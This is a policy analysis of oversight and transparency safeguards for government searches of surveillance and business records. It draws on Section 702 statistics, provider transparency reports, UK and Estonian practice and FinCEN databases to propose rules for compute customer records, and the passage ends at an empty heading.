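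### A board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board advises on whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. It can't give agencies orders, but its reports are influential because its members come from both parties and can see classified material. Several recommendations in its 2023 study of Section 702 became law in RISAA.

In January 2025 the White House dismissed the board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and members Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, all Democrats. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Privacy Board Members Hire Arnold & Porter Over Trump Firings* reported that this left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a board designed for five. LeBlanc explained in an interview with Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that the board legally needs at least three members to conduct business.

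LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their dismissals were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Under the order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the president could remove Felten only for cause or once the Senate had confirmed a successor.

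The government appealed. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained why it would not keep the two in office during the case. It said that wrongly shielding officials from the president's control harms the public interest. The two argued that the board could not do its job without them, but the judges noted that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about another agency and still sided with the president.

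The case seems to be unresolved. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James 2026) was still urging the court to protect the board. Even a victory might not restore the board's quorum. The May 2025 order allowed Felten to stay no later than 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but LeBlanc and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

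The board's staff published a report on Section 702 on 2 April 2026. The full board had approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the report, which the staff released under a policy for periods when the board has too few members. The staff concluded that RISAA's reforms appear to be working and that Section 702 has more privacy protections than any comparable program in U.S. history.

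The staff had access to secret records, exchanged several rounds of questions with the agencies, and persuaded them to declassify some details, so the 2026 report's figures and descriptions are useful. Its conclusions carry less weight, because no bipartisan group of members debated them and nobody could publish a dissent. In 2023, a majority of three members, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, wanted to require the FISC's approval for the FBI's searches on Americans. Williams was one of the two members who disagreed. The 2026 report's findings do not include that proposal.

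A full board might also have argued over the FBI's filter tool. The staff judged that the tool's privacy risks were probably minimal, because it nearly always showed messages the user's first search had already found. The FISC objected to filters two weeks before the report came out, but the staff's analysis covers only procedures the court approved in 2025.

### The British commissioner

The United Kingdom combines several of these jobs in one office. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads a group of current and former senior judges called judicial commissioners. A minister who wants to authorize an interception must usually get a judicial commissioner's approval before it starts. The judge considers whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. If the judge refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose decision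 is final, to reconsider. In an emergency the interception can begin first, but a judge must review it within three working days.

A British agency also generally needs a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to pick out the messages of someone in Britain from foreign communications it has collected in bulk. American agencies can run this type of search without a judge's approval. The British rule is weaker for information about a message, such as who sent it and when.

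British practice for records is closer to what a compute customer database would need. A separate office under the commissioner approves most police requests for customer and traffic records from communications companies, although intelligence agencies can approve many of their own requests on national security grounds. When an intelligence agency holds a large collection of personal records, a judicial commissioner approves the warrant to keep and use it. Staff can then search the collection without asking a judge each time, and the commissioner's inspectors check their searches later.

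Those inspectors visit agencies, read the written reasons for searches and question the people who ran them. Agencies must give the inspectors access to their computer systems, access that NSD doesn't have at the FBI.

The commissioner's annual report must give the number of errors the office learned of, the number it considered serious, and the number of affected people it told. An error is serious only if it caused someone significant harm. If it is in the public interest, the commissioner tells that person about the error so that they can complain to a special tribunal. By contrast, most Americans whom the FBI improperly searches for never find out. Annual reports have described cases in which a mistake over an internet address led police to an innocent person. A similar mistake could easily happen with the login addresses in a compute customer record.

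The prime minister publishes the annual report and, after consulting the commissioner, can remove passages that would harm national security. The reports often appear more than a year after the period they cover, but they are published routinely, whereas the public often learns of American violations only when the government releases a redacted court opinion.

A British commissioner also has better job protection. Commissioners serve renewable three-year terms, and both houses of Parliament must vote to remove one early, except in cases such as a criminal conviction. The arrangement has weaknesses, since the government provides the office's budget and the office inspects surveillance that its own judges approved.

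Prior approval also fails if the agency hides a problem. In 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, disclosed that it had been breaking the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. It had known of the risks for years while judges continued to approve its warrants. Like the FISC, the judges could assess only what the agency told them. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

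### Who would oversee Commerce's searches

The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate improper searches of compute customer records and demand the query log. That official has the same legal protection from dismissal as the inspectors general Trump dismissed in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could also examine the searches and publish what it found. Its head is harder to dismiss because only Congress can do so. Neither office could order Commerce to change its rules.

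The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee oversee export controls. They could hold hearings and demand documents, but they would first need to know what to ask for. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would probably have little role even if it regained its members. Its job is to review counterterrorism (EPIC, 2025), and most searches of these records would concern export violations, hacking or AI training. If the FBI or an intelligence agency received copies of the records, that agency's inspector general could examine how its staff used them.

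The courts would have the smallest role. The FISC reviews Section 702 procedures each year because Congress requires it to, but that duty does not cover business records at Commerce, and no court would review those searches yearly unless Congress required it. A judge might consider a particular search if prosecutors used the results at trial, or if a cloud provider challenged a demand. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's work under that law from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A company that suspected an improper search could still bring a constitutional claim, but only if it learned of the search.

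## Public reports by agencies and cloud providers

Most government searches stay secret, so the companies affected can't challenge them. Published totals partly make up for this by letting outsiders see how often officials search and whether that is changing, though they don't tell a company that officials have looked at its file. Agencies publish the totals for Section 702 data, while totals for customer records come mainly from the providers that receive the demands.

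### The FBI's yearly totals

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published surveillance statistics every year since 2014. The early statistics left out FBI searches for Americans because Congress had exempted the bureau from that count. ODNI began publishing the FBI's figures voluntarily in its report for 2021, and RISAA later made them compulsory. The table combines earlier official figures with the latest ones from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

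| Year to November | U.S. person queries | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Up 248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Down 96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34% |

Most of the increase in 2021 came from one investigation. Foreign hackers had tried to break into critical infrastructure in the United States, and the FBI ran large batch queries to look for victims. The queries contained about 1.9 million search terms, according to the government's report for that year.

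ODNI also changed how it counts searches. It originally counted repeated searches for the same term separately, but in its report for 2022 it began counting each term only once per year and recalculated the two earlier totals. The 2020 figure fell from about 1.3 million to 852,894, and the 2021 figure from about 3.4 million to 2,964,643. Comparing the old 2021 figure with the new 2022 figure therefore exaggerates the drop.

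Even so, the FBI's searches did fall in 2022. By the old counting method, they totaled about 204,000 that year, down about 86 percent from about 1.5 million in 2021, excluding the hacking investigation. The most likely cause is the new default setting introduced in mid-2021, though attorneys also began approving large batches that June.

The 2024 total covers the months in which RISAA's approval rule took effect. ODNI attributed that year's decrease largely to technical and policy controls, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. In its explanation for 2025, ODNI also mentioned "individual caution", which is consistent with some FBI witnesses' concern that staff were avoiding useful searches.

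The FBI's yearly total of U.S. person queries is a count of search terms, not people. One American might account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. Batch queries can also inflate the total, because if one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI's systems count all 50 as U.S. person queries. But an analyst who searches for the same address every week adds only one to the total.

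The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 search terms for 2025. This is close to the FBI's figure, but these agencies count differently. The NSA's share consists of terms its lawyers approved, whether or not anybody used them. When NSA staff search only for details such as who contacted whom, the agency counts every search, so 15 searches for one phone number count as 15. It reported 8,328 of these searches for 2025.

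RISAA also requires the FBI to estimate how many terms it used for certain purposes. For 2025 it reported 786 terms that it searched mainly to protect the American concerned, such as the target of a foreign hacker, and 3,934 that belonged to the subject or target of an FBI investigation. The rest of the 7,413 total weren't necessarily used for other purposes, because the FBI began recording purposes only on 1 January 2025, a month into the reporting year, and left out test searches and searches whose purpose the user wasn't sure of.

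### What the totals leave out

A drop in the number of searches doesn't show that the FBI is following the rules. If it ran 100 proper searches one year and 10 improper ones the next, the total would fall by 90 percent while its conduct got worse. Only an audit can show whether the searches were justified.

The totals also leave out searches that staff ran with the filter tool before early 2025 and searches for Americans whom users labeled as foreigners, so the true figure is probably higher for every year in the table.

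A higher total isn't necessarily a bad sign either. RISAA banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, yet the FBI reported 1,081 such searches for 2025, up from 113 the year before. It ran them all to find material that the government had to preserve or disclose in court cases, which can include evidence that helps a defendant. FBI staff looked at the results of only 245 of the searches.

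The FBI told Congress that 38 percent of queries returned Section 702 data in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported. If those percentages apply to the yearly totals, about 2,100 queries returned data in each year, even though the FBI ran 1,895 more queries in 2025. The extra queries probably exposed few additional messages, but they may still have been useful, since an analyst can rule out a suspicion when nothing comes back.

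The choice of starting year can make the FBI look better or worse. The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, reports a 94 percent drop in queries from 2022 to 2025. From 2024 to 2025, however, queries rose 34 percent, which ODNI (2026) called a slight increase in a press release. The time periods also cause confusion. The fact sheet labels the figures as calendar years, while Nextgov/FCW presented the two latest totals as though they covered only December 2024 and November 2025.

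Counting court orders can be even more misleading than counting searches. Another part of FISA lets the government seek court orders for certain business records. ODNI reported eight such orders for 2024 and three for 2025, but the number of email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers in the records collected rose from 63,260 to 268,369.

### What the providers count

The most useful figures on compute customer records would be how often officials demanded account data about business customers and how often they got it. Microsoft comes closest to publishing these.

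Microsoft received 27,412 demands about consumer accounts from law enforcement agencies around the world from July to December 2025, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. It handed over only account data, such as a name or login addresses, in about 61 percent of cases, and content, such as emails or files, in about 5 percent. It rejected about 21 percent of the demands and found no data for the other 13 percent.

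Microsoft received only 190 demands about enterprise customers, which include any organization that subscribes to Azure, its cloud computing service. It handed over content in 45 cases and only account data in 49. It reports the other 96 as one total that combines demands it rejected, demands it had no data for, and demands that investigators withdrew or took to the customer instead, so readers can't tell how many it rejected.

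The company adds that none of these disclosures involved content belonging to Azure's business, government or educational customers. That statement covers the data customers keep on rented servers, but not compute customer records, which are account data. Some of the 49 disclosures of account data could have been about Azure customers.

Every six months, Google's *Transparency Report* gives the number of government requests, the number of accounts they cover, and the percentage of requests for which Google disclosed some data. It gives separate figures for business cloud customers. The percentage doesn't distinguish requests that Google refused from those for which it found no data. Google says it tries to narrow requests that ask for too much, but a narrowed request would presumably still count as one that led to a disclosure.

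Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, emphasizes a much narrower figure, its disclosures to the U.S. government of content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It made none from 2020, when it started reporting the number, to June 2025. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* cites this to reassure foreign customers about the 2018 law of the same name, which can require American providers to hand over data they hold abroad. The figure excludes account data, content stored in the United States, and disclosures to other governments. AWS separately publishes regular counts of the demands it receives.

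OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell the use of AI models, not raw computing power, but some of the data they hold resembles a compute customer record. OpenAI's account data, for example, includes payment information and transaction history. OpenAI received 57 requests for account data in the second half of 2024, 224 in the second half of 2025, and 620 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* and earlier reports. The increase could reflect greater interest from investigators, more users, or both.

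In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 percent of requests for account data and 83 percent of requests for content, such as what users typed. Requests for content usually need a judge's warrant, which may explain why more of them succeeded. Agencies don't need a court order to make an emergency request, but OpenAI disclosed data for only one of ten. OpenAI (2026) requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury before it will disclose data in an emergency.

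Anthropic received 20 requests for account data in the same six months, covering 55 accounts, and provided data for seven of them. It also received two requests for content and provided data for both. It separately counts seven requests to preserve data. These require a company to keep records while investigators get a legal order, but don't require it to hand anything over. Including them would raise Anthropic's total from 22 to 29, so comparisons between companies depend on whether each one counts them.

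### Five figures that don't add up

Taking one figure from each company shows how little the reports have in common.

| Provider | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 190 | Law enforcement demands about business customers | U.S. national security demands |
| Google | 2,667 | Requests that Google can identify as coming through diplomatic procedures | Requests that agencies sent to Google directly |
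| AWS | 0 | Disclosures to the U.S. government of business or government customers' content stored abroad | Account data and content stored in the United States |
| OpenAI | 620 | Requests for account data | Whether OpenAI disclosed anything |
| Anthropic | 55 | Accounts covered by requests for account data | Whether Anthropic disclosed anything |

The sum of these figures, 3,532, is meaningless because it mixes demands, accounts and disclosures. Some of the figures also cover only business customers, while others cover all customers.

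Choosing more similar figures would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic counts the accounts that requests covered. Investigators may also send demands about one suspect to several companies, so adding up the demands would overstate the number of suspects. Reporting periods also differ. Most of these companies' reports cover January to June or July to December, but the latest report from Oracle (2026), another large cloud provider, covers October to March.

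Even one company's figures can be hard to combine. Google's global total already includes its business requests, so adding the two figures would count those requests twice. Microsoft has changed its categories over the years, so *Microsoft Law Enforcement Requests*, an independent dataset built from its reports, warns users never to add the sections together.

Microsoft and AWS both ask officials who want a business customer's data to get it from the customer instead. If the official agrees, the provider doesn't record a disclosure, although the government may still get the data. Redirecting officials this way makes sense for an employee's emails, which the employer can produce. It would work badly for many compute customer records, because an investigator who suspects a customer of lying about its owners won't want to ask that customer.

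### Reporting in bands

All the figures above exclude U.S. national security demands, including national security letters and orders under FISA. Providers may publish the number of these demands only as a range. Before 2014, they couldn't publish even ranges for FISA orders. Several technology companies sued, the government agreed to allow ranges, and Congress wrote similar rules into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

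A provider that reports different kinds of demand separately must use bands of 500 or 1,000. If it combines them into one total, it can use bands of 250 every six months, or bands of 100 for a yearly total that it publishes after a one-year delay. OpenAI chose bands of 250 and reported 0–249 demands for the second half of 2025. Anthropic chose bands of 100 and reported 0–99 for 2024.

A provider that received seven demands last year and one that received none may both publish "0–99". If the first provider receives 99 this year, it will publish the same band, even though the number has risen fourteenfold.

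Reporting bands hide much more when the numbers are small. For the first half of 2025, Microsoft reported that FISA orders for content affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, so the exact number would add little. It reported the number of those orders as 0–499, which could mean a single order or nearly three a day. Demands about companies that rent large amounts of computing power would almost certainly fall into the lowest band every year.

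A provider that has never received a national security letter is under no secrecy order and can say publicly that it has received none. Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, found such statements from 13 of the 41 companies whose figures they collected. Some companies publish the statement regularly, as a "warrant canary", so that readers will notice if it disappears. Its disappearance isn't reliable evidence that the company has received a letter, since a company might also drop the statement on a lawyer's advice or by accident.

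### Twitter's lawsuit

In April 2014, Twitter gave the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013, seeking permission to publish the exact numbers. The FBI answered that the numbers were classified. Twitter sued that October, arguing that the First Amendment protected its right to publish them.

In 2020 a federal judge in California ruled for the government after reading classified explanations that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in March 2023. It accepted that Twitter had a free-speech interest in publishing the numbers and applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the government to pass. But it agreed that exact figures could help foreign adversaries learn which services the government was watching and when its attention shifted. The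 Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal from X, formerly Twitter, in January 2024.

The government's concern is reasonable for a provider with few customers, where a reported change from zero to one could alert the only plausible suspect. It is weaker for old figures. The numbers in Twitter's draft were more than nine years old when the Ninth Circuit ruled, and a spy would have had trouble using them. Congress could let companies publish exact numbers after a long delay. The ruling upheld the limits as constitutional, but Congress can still relax them.

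### Errors in the official figures

Published totals can deter abuse only if they are accurate and someone checks them. Bellon and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested this for national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 of them a year from 2023 to 2025, according to ODNI.

The team combined official statistics going back to 2003, the transparency reports of 55 American companies, and about 360 letters that companies had published once they were free to do so. Collecting the data took a lot of manual work because some companies had put their figures in blog posts, support forum answers or blurry images.

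Two government offices publish the number of requests for information made in national security letters. One letter can contain several requests, such as for the details of three email accounts. The Justice Department reports its count to Congress, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence includes a total in its yearly report. The two counts should match, and they did in six of the eight years from 2015 to 2022.

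| Year | Justice Department | ODNI | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 64,006 | 63,466 | 63,466 |
| 2021 | 31,825 | 39,214 | 31,825 |

In the 2019 error, someone swapped two digits and wrote 19,601 instead of 19,061 in one of the categories that make up the total. The 2021 error was more serious because it made ODNI's total 23 percent too high. Bellon and colleagues found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either mistake. After the team reported the errors, the Justice Department's National Security Division corrected the 2019 figure, and the team learned that ODNI would correct the 2021 figure in its report due in spring 2025.

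Another discrepancy remains unexplained. The file numbers on the published letters rise roughly in order, as if the FBI assigned them one after another, but they rise faster than the official count of letters. The FBI may have prepared some letters and never sent them. Yet the file numbers also jumped in 2014–2015 and 2018–2019, when the official count showed no similar jump. ODNI didn't comment. The discrepancy doesn't prove that the official count is wrong, since outsiders don't know how the FBI assigns the numbers.

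The team couldn't settle the question with the companies' figures. The official number of letters was higher than the companies' combined maximum, which means many recipients publish nothing. The two series tended to rise and fall together after 2013, so the team found no contradiction. However, the bands are too wide for a closer check.

ODNI officials told the researchers that the system for tracking the letters was not designed to count them, that agencies used different methods and time periods, and that they had few staff for the work. They also worried about accidentally revealing secrets, which is why the government publishes many documents as scanned images. These contain no hidden data but are hard for software to read.

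The team recommended publishing the figures as plain text files, printing earlier years alongside the latest one, and explaining unusual changes. These improvements would take little work. Printing earlier years might have exposed the 2021 error sooner, because the false total was 62 percent higher than the 2020 total. The team also suggested giving the whole job to one agency. That would prevent contradictory figures but remove the check that revealed both mistakes. It would be safer to have two offices count separately and explain any difference before publication.

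### Telling the customer

Notice helps the particular customer whose records the government wants, whereas totals only show the public how many demands there are. A customer who hears of a demand in advance can ask a court to block or narrow it. One who hears afterward can still complain, and may know something an auditor doesn't, for example that a suspicious login address belongs to a contractor.

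Microsoft says it notifies customers before disclosing their data, except where the law forbids notice or in unusual cases such as emergencies. It may also withhold notice if an account has been hacked, since the notice could go to the hacker. If a secrecy order bars it from notifying a business customer, it tries to persuade the agency to let it inform a suitable person at the business. Anthropic also promises notice unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

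AWS promises customers reasonable notice of demands for their content so that they can seek a court's protection, according to AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*. Customer content is the data that customers store or process on AWS's servers, and the promise doesn't clearly extend to the records AWS keeps about the customers themselves. A company that rents chips from AWS might therefore hear about a demand for its files but not about one for its payment history.

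These policies matter because the Stored Communications Act doesn't require the government to tell customers that it has obtained their account records. If the provider doesn't tell them either, they will probably never find out unless the records are used as evidence in court.

### Nondisclosure orders

Before prosecutors can get a nondisclosure order, a judge must find reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, lead to witness intimidation, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. The law sets no maximum length for the order.

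In 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these secrecy orders. The company said it had received about 2,600 of them in 18 months, and that more than two-thirds had no end date. In October 2017 the department told its prosecutors to justify each request individually and generally to ask for no more than a year of secrecy. Microsoft then dropped the suit because it had obtained much of what it wanted. But the change was a department policy, which later officials could reverse.

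Microsoft told a House committee in June 2021 that it had received up to 3,500 secret demands a year for the previous five years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says it receives thousands of secret data requests each year*. The company considered many of them unjustified. The House passed the NDO Fairness Act in 2022 and again in 2023, which would have set time limits on secrecy orders and made judges explain in writing why secrecy was necessary, but the Senate did not pass either version.

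National security demands are even harder for a customer to discover. The FBI can attach a nondisclosure order to a national security letter without asking a judge if a senior official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, interfere with an investigation, or cause certain other harms. Since 2015 the recipient has been able to demand a judge's review, and the FBI must periodically reconsider whether the secrecy is still necessary. When the FBI lifts the order, Microsoft tells the customer. Microsoft says the law never allows it to disclose an individual FISA order.

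It is hard to tell how long the secrecy usually lasts, partly because companies published only about 0.3 percent of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020. Among the letters that companies have published, the more recent ones appear to have become public sooner after the FBI issued them, but Bellon and colleagues point out that this would happen even if secrecy periods had not become shorter. A letter from 2022 with an eight-year secrecy order won't become public until 2030, so the recent letters now available are those with short orders.

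Some secrecy is necessary, since a hacker who learned of a demand for records could abandon the account within minutes. That justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. If secrecy had a fixed end date and a judge had to approve each extension, the government would have to explain why the danger continues. Customers who turned out to be innocent could also learn that investigators had looked at their records.

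### Estonia's data tracker

Once an agency has its own copy of the records, the provider can't tell customers who searches that copy, so notice has to come from the government.

Since 2017, residents of Estonia have been able to see when government bodies looked up their data in participating databases. They log in to the state's online portal with their electronic identity and open a service called the data tracker, which lists lookups with the date, institution and purpose. Someone who doesn't understand an entry can ask the institution to explain it, and can complain to the data protection authority if the answer is unsatisfactory.

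Such a service enlists people with a strong interest in finding errors. An auditor may see nothing odd in a log entry showing that a tax official checked a person's address, but that person may recognize the official's office as a former spouse's workplace. Estonian authorities have fined police officers and health workers for looking people up out of curiosity, so the temptation exists even where staff know the system records their searches.

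The tracker covers only databases that have joined, and it generally names the institution, not the individual official. The state can also keep some searches off the list, such as those for criminal investigations. These exceptions would cover many of the searches officials are likely to make of compute customer records.

It also depends on the underlying logs. If a tool searches a database without logging the search, as the FBI's filter did, the list shown to the person concerned will omit that search.

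## Applying these safeguards to compute customer records

The U.S. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) already runs two databases that resemble the one Commerce would need, one of reports on who owns companies and one of reports on suspicious payments. Investigators from other agencies search both. Treasury wrote its search rules for business data, so they are in some ways a better model than the FBI's.

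### Company ownership records

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, so that investigators could see who was behind a shell company. The Act defines beneficial owners much as Commerce's 2024 proposal does. FinCEN opened the database in January 2024.

The conditions for searching it appear in the eCFR's *Availability of beneficial ownership information reported under this part*, the government's online text of Treasury's access rule. A federal agency that wants ownership data for an investigation or for intelligence work must:

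- sign an agreement with FinCEN on how it will protect the data
- have its head personally approve its safeguards, and certify every six months that they meet the rule
- ask for as little information as is practical
- give specific reasons why the information in each request is relevant to its work
- keep a permanent record of each request, with the date, the person's name, the reason, and enough detail to reconstruct that reason later
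- limit access to trained staff who are working directly on the matter
- audit its own use every year and cooperate with a yearly audit by FinCEN

State and local police also need a court's permission.

The personal certification makes a named official accountable if the safeguards aren't followed in practice. But that official is unlikely to know about any particular search. The agency head can delegate the certification for each request, and the rule doesn't require the delegate to be someone other than the person searching. In that respect, the rule is weaker than the FBI's current rules.

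The rule is also looser for Treasury's own employees, who can access the information if their duties require it and they follow safeguards that Treasury sets for itself. Copying this arrangement would be a mistake, because Commerce would probably be the main user of its own database and the strictest rules would apply only to other agencies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) must review the safeguards every year for seven years. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2025), 100 people at four agencies had run nearly 1,700 searches by late October 2024. Two agencies in the pilot program had planned to rely on FinCEN's query log as their only record. FinCEN then told agencies to keep whatever an auditor would need to reconstruct a search, such as the related investigation file.

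FinCEN began monthly reviews of the log in May 2025. Its staff check a sample for inadequate reasons, search terms unrelated to the stated reason, and unusually large numbers of searches. By March 2026 they had found no problems, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). This is only weak evidence that users behaved well, because there were few searches to review and someone with a plausible cover story could pass all three checks. FinCEN had also started its first yearly audits of agencies but gave no date for finishing them, and it had not decided which violations would cause an agency to lose access.

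The model has had little testing because the government has since ended most of the reporting. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies, cutting the number required to report from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and promised to delete the information Americans had already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to reverse the rule and stop the deletion. It was unclear whether the deletion had begun, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

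In March 2026, a year after the exemption, the database still held about 16.4 million reports. Only about 15,000 came from foreign companies, but users could search the whole database. A law on compute customer records should say when the government must delete records it no longer has the power to collect, and should require it to keep the query log longer than the records themselves.

### Suspicious-activity reports

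Banks must report large cash transactions and payments they suspect involve a crime to FinCEN. Investigators search these reports far more often than ownership records. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran more than 3.9 million searches in a year, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026).

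Routine checks on such searches can be weak. IRS's *BSA Search* (2025), part of the agency's staff manual, tells users to enter a case number and a brief description, and accepts "case research" as a description. Managers must review each employee's search history at least once a year. The history covers up to 13 months, so a manager who reviews it more than about a month late can no longer see the oldest searches.

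In a stricter method from the same manual, employees without direct access fill in a form, have their manager sign it and send it to a "gatekeeper", who runs the search and keeps the form for six years. Commerce could appoint two or three gatekeepers to run all searches of compute customer records. The person requesting information would never browse the database, and the gatekeeper could remove anything from the results that the request didn't cover. But gatekeepers could misuse their own access, so the auditor would have to check their searches too.

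Copies of the data have caused larger problems. By 2019, FinCEN had given about 14,000 outside users access to its search system. It had also sent complete copies to 11 agencies, which gave access to about 35,000 people, according to the Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). Most outside users were therefore searching copies, and FinCEN's query log would not cover those searches. FinCEN had not documented why each agency needed a copy, and a banking regulator had received the data for more than ten years without a written agreement. FinCEN now says it will reassess each agency's need every five years.

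FinCEN may also have been unaware of misuse on its own system. Agencies were supposed to notify FinCEN when they cut off an employee's access for improper searches, but FinCEN could not produce a record of any such notice, according to the Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024). An agency sharing compute customer records should require these notices and check for them, since the same person might have misused several databases.

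### Asking the provider to search

Treasury has another method that doesn't require investigators to search a database. Under Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency gives FinCEN the name of someone it suspects of terrorism or significant money laundering. Every two weeks, FinCEN makes the latest requests available to more than 14,000 financial institutions, according to FinCEN (2021). The institutions search their own records and report any matches, so the agency learns where the suspect has accounts without seeing anything about other customers.

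The drawback is that thousands of banks learn the suspect's name. They must keep it confidential, but they don't have to keep records of their searches, although FinCEN recommends it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

Fewer companies rent out large amounts of computing power, so fewer people would see each name. However, some of these companies compete with their customers. Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models, and either might benefit from knowing that a rival developer was under investigation. Each provider should let only a small compliance team see these requests and log who views them.

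### What carries over from Section 702

Several of the FBI's problems could easily recur with compute customer records.

| FBI problem | How it could recur | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches included intercepted messages by default | A search for a company's owners also brings up its training report | Show only ownership data unless the user justifies seeing more |
| Batch queries spread one mistake across thousands of people | An analyst opens the file of every customer in a country for one general reason | Compare the customers with a list of barred firms and show only the matches |
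| A choice from a menu revealed little about the reason | "Export controls" fits almost every search | Require specific facts about the company |
| A filter tool ran searches that nobody logged | Another agency searches its own copy of the records | Refuse to hand out complete copies, and keep one log for all users |

The U.S. person label would not work well for compute customer records. Many customers will be foreign companies, some with American owners, and officials could easily mislabel them. Foreign companies also have trade secrets, and they may rent from another country's providers if they think American officials can read their records freely. If the same safeguards covered every customer, officials wouldn't need the label and couldn't leave it off by mistake. An agency that ran only a few hundred searches a year could manage this.

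Commerce would also need a different query standard, since most of its searches would not be for foreign intelligence. It could require users to have specific facts suggesting a violation of a named rule, or a hacking attack, and to show that the records requested would help confirm it. Under the second condition, a suspicion about ownership would not justify reading a training schedule.

Improper searches of private messages mainly harm people's privacy, but with compute customer records, the main dangers are that an official will leak a trade secret, help a favored company or punish a critic. Anyone who can search the records should therefore declare any investments in, or recent jobs at, AI and chip companies. The software could then block their searches on those companies and their direct competitors.

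Favoritism is hard to spot in a single log entry. Suppose 12 customers have each gained a Chinese shareholder, and officials search for only three, all competitors of a company with friends at the agency. Each search might meet the query standard. But if only four of the 12 are competitors, the chance that three picked at random would all be competitors is 4 in 220, or just under 2 percent. To notice this, an auditor has to look at the nine companies that officials didn't search for, which requires access to the agency's tips and warnings as well as its query log.

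### A proper query

In the following hypothetical example, cloud providers keep the records and a law lets Commerce demand them under the safeguards shown.

In March 2028 an informant tells a Commerce analyst that Aster Point, a small company in Singapore, is renting chips for Quillon. Quillon is a Chinese firm that can't rent large numbers of advanced American chips without a license. The analyst checks Singapore's company register and finds that one of Aster Point's directors has also signed contracts for Quillon. Aster Point rents from a provider called Tessel, at its data center in Malaysia.

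1. On 6 March the analyst requests a comparison. The request lists 14 names, bank accounts and network addresses that Commerce already connects with Quillon, and asks whether any of them appear in Aster Point's record.
2. The analyst gives the director's link to Quillon as the reason. The informant's name stays in the case file, and the log contains only the file number.
3. On 7 March a lawyer from another office approves the request but limits it to the past six months.
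4. Tessel receives the demand without the reason. Its compliance team confirms that the demand is genuine, makes the comparison and logs what it releases.
5. Tessel reports two matches. A Quillon subsidiary pays Aster Point's bills, and someone has logged in to the account from a Quillon office.
6. The analyst uses these matches to get approval for a second demand, which asks for the largest number of chips that Aster Point has rented at once. The answer is 2,400 H100s, about three times the threshold in Commerce's 2026 rule.
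7. In April an auditor from the inspector general's office reads both log entries and matches them with Tessel's log. The auditor also confirms from the case file that the analyst knew about the director before making the request.
8. A judge allows six months of secrecy and later extends it by another six. In March 2029, after Commerce has stopped the rental, Tessel tells Aster Point about both demands.
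9. Commerce adds two demands and one customer to its public totals for 2028.

The analyst never sees what Aster Point was computing or when it expected to finish, because the case didn't depend on either. If the first comparison had found nothing, an innocent company would have disclosed very little.

The comparison can also miss a guilty customer. If Quillon had paid through an account that Commerce didn't know about and used a new network address, Tessel would have reported no matches. The analyst could then ask to see the whole ownership file, but the lawyer should want stronger evidence before approving that.

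Notice is useful even in a justified case. Aster Point might be able to show that the suspicious login came from a building that Quillon shares with 30 other companies. Commerce should hear that explanation before it imposes a penalty, so the secrecy should end by then.

### An improper query

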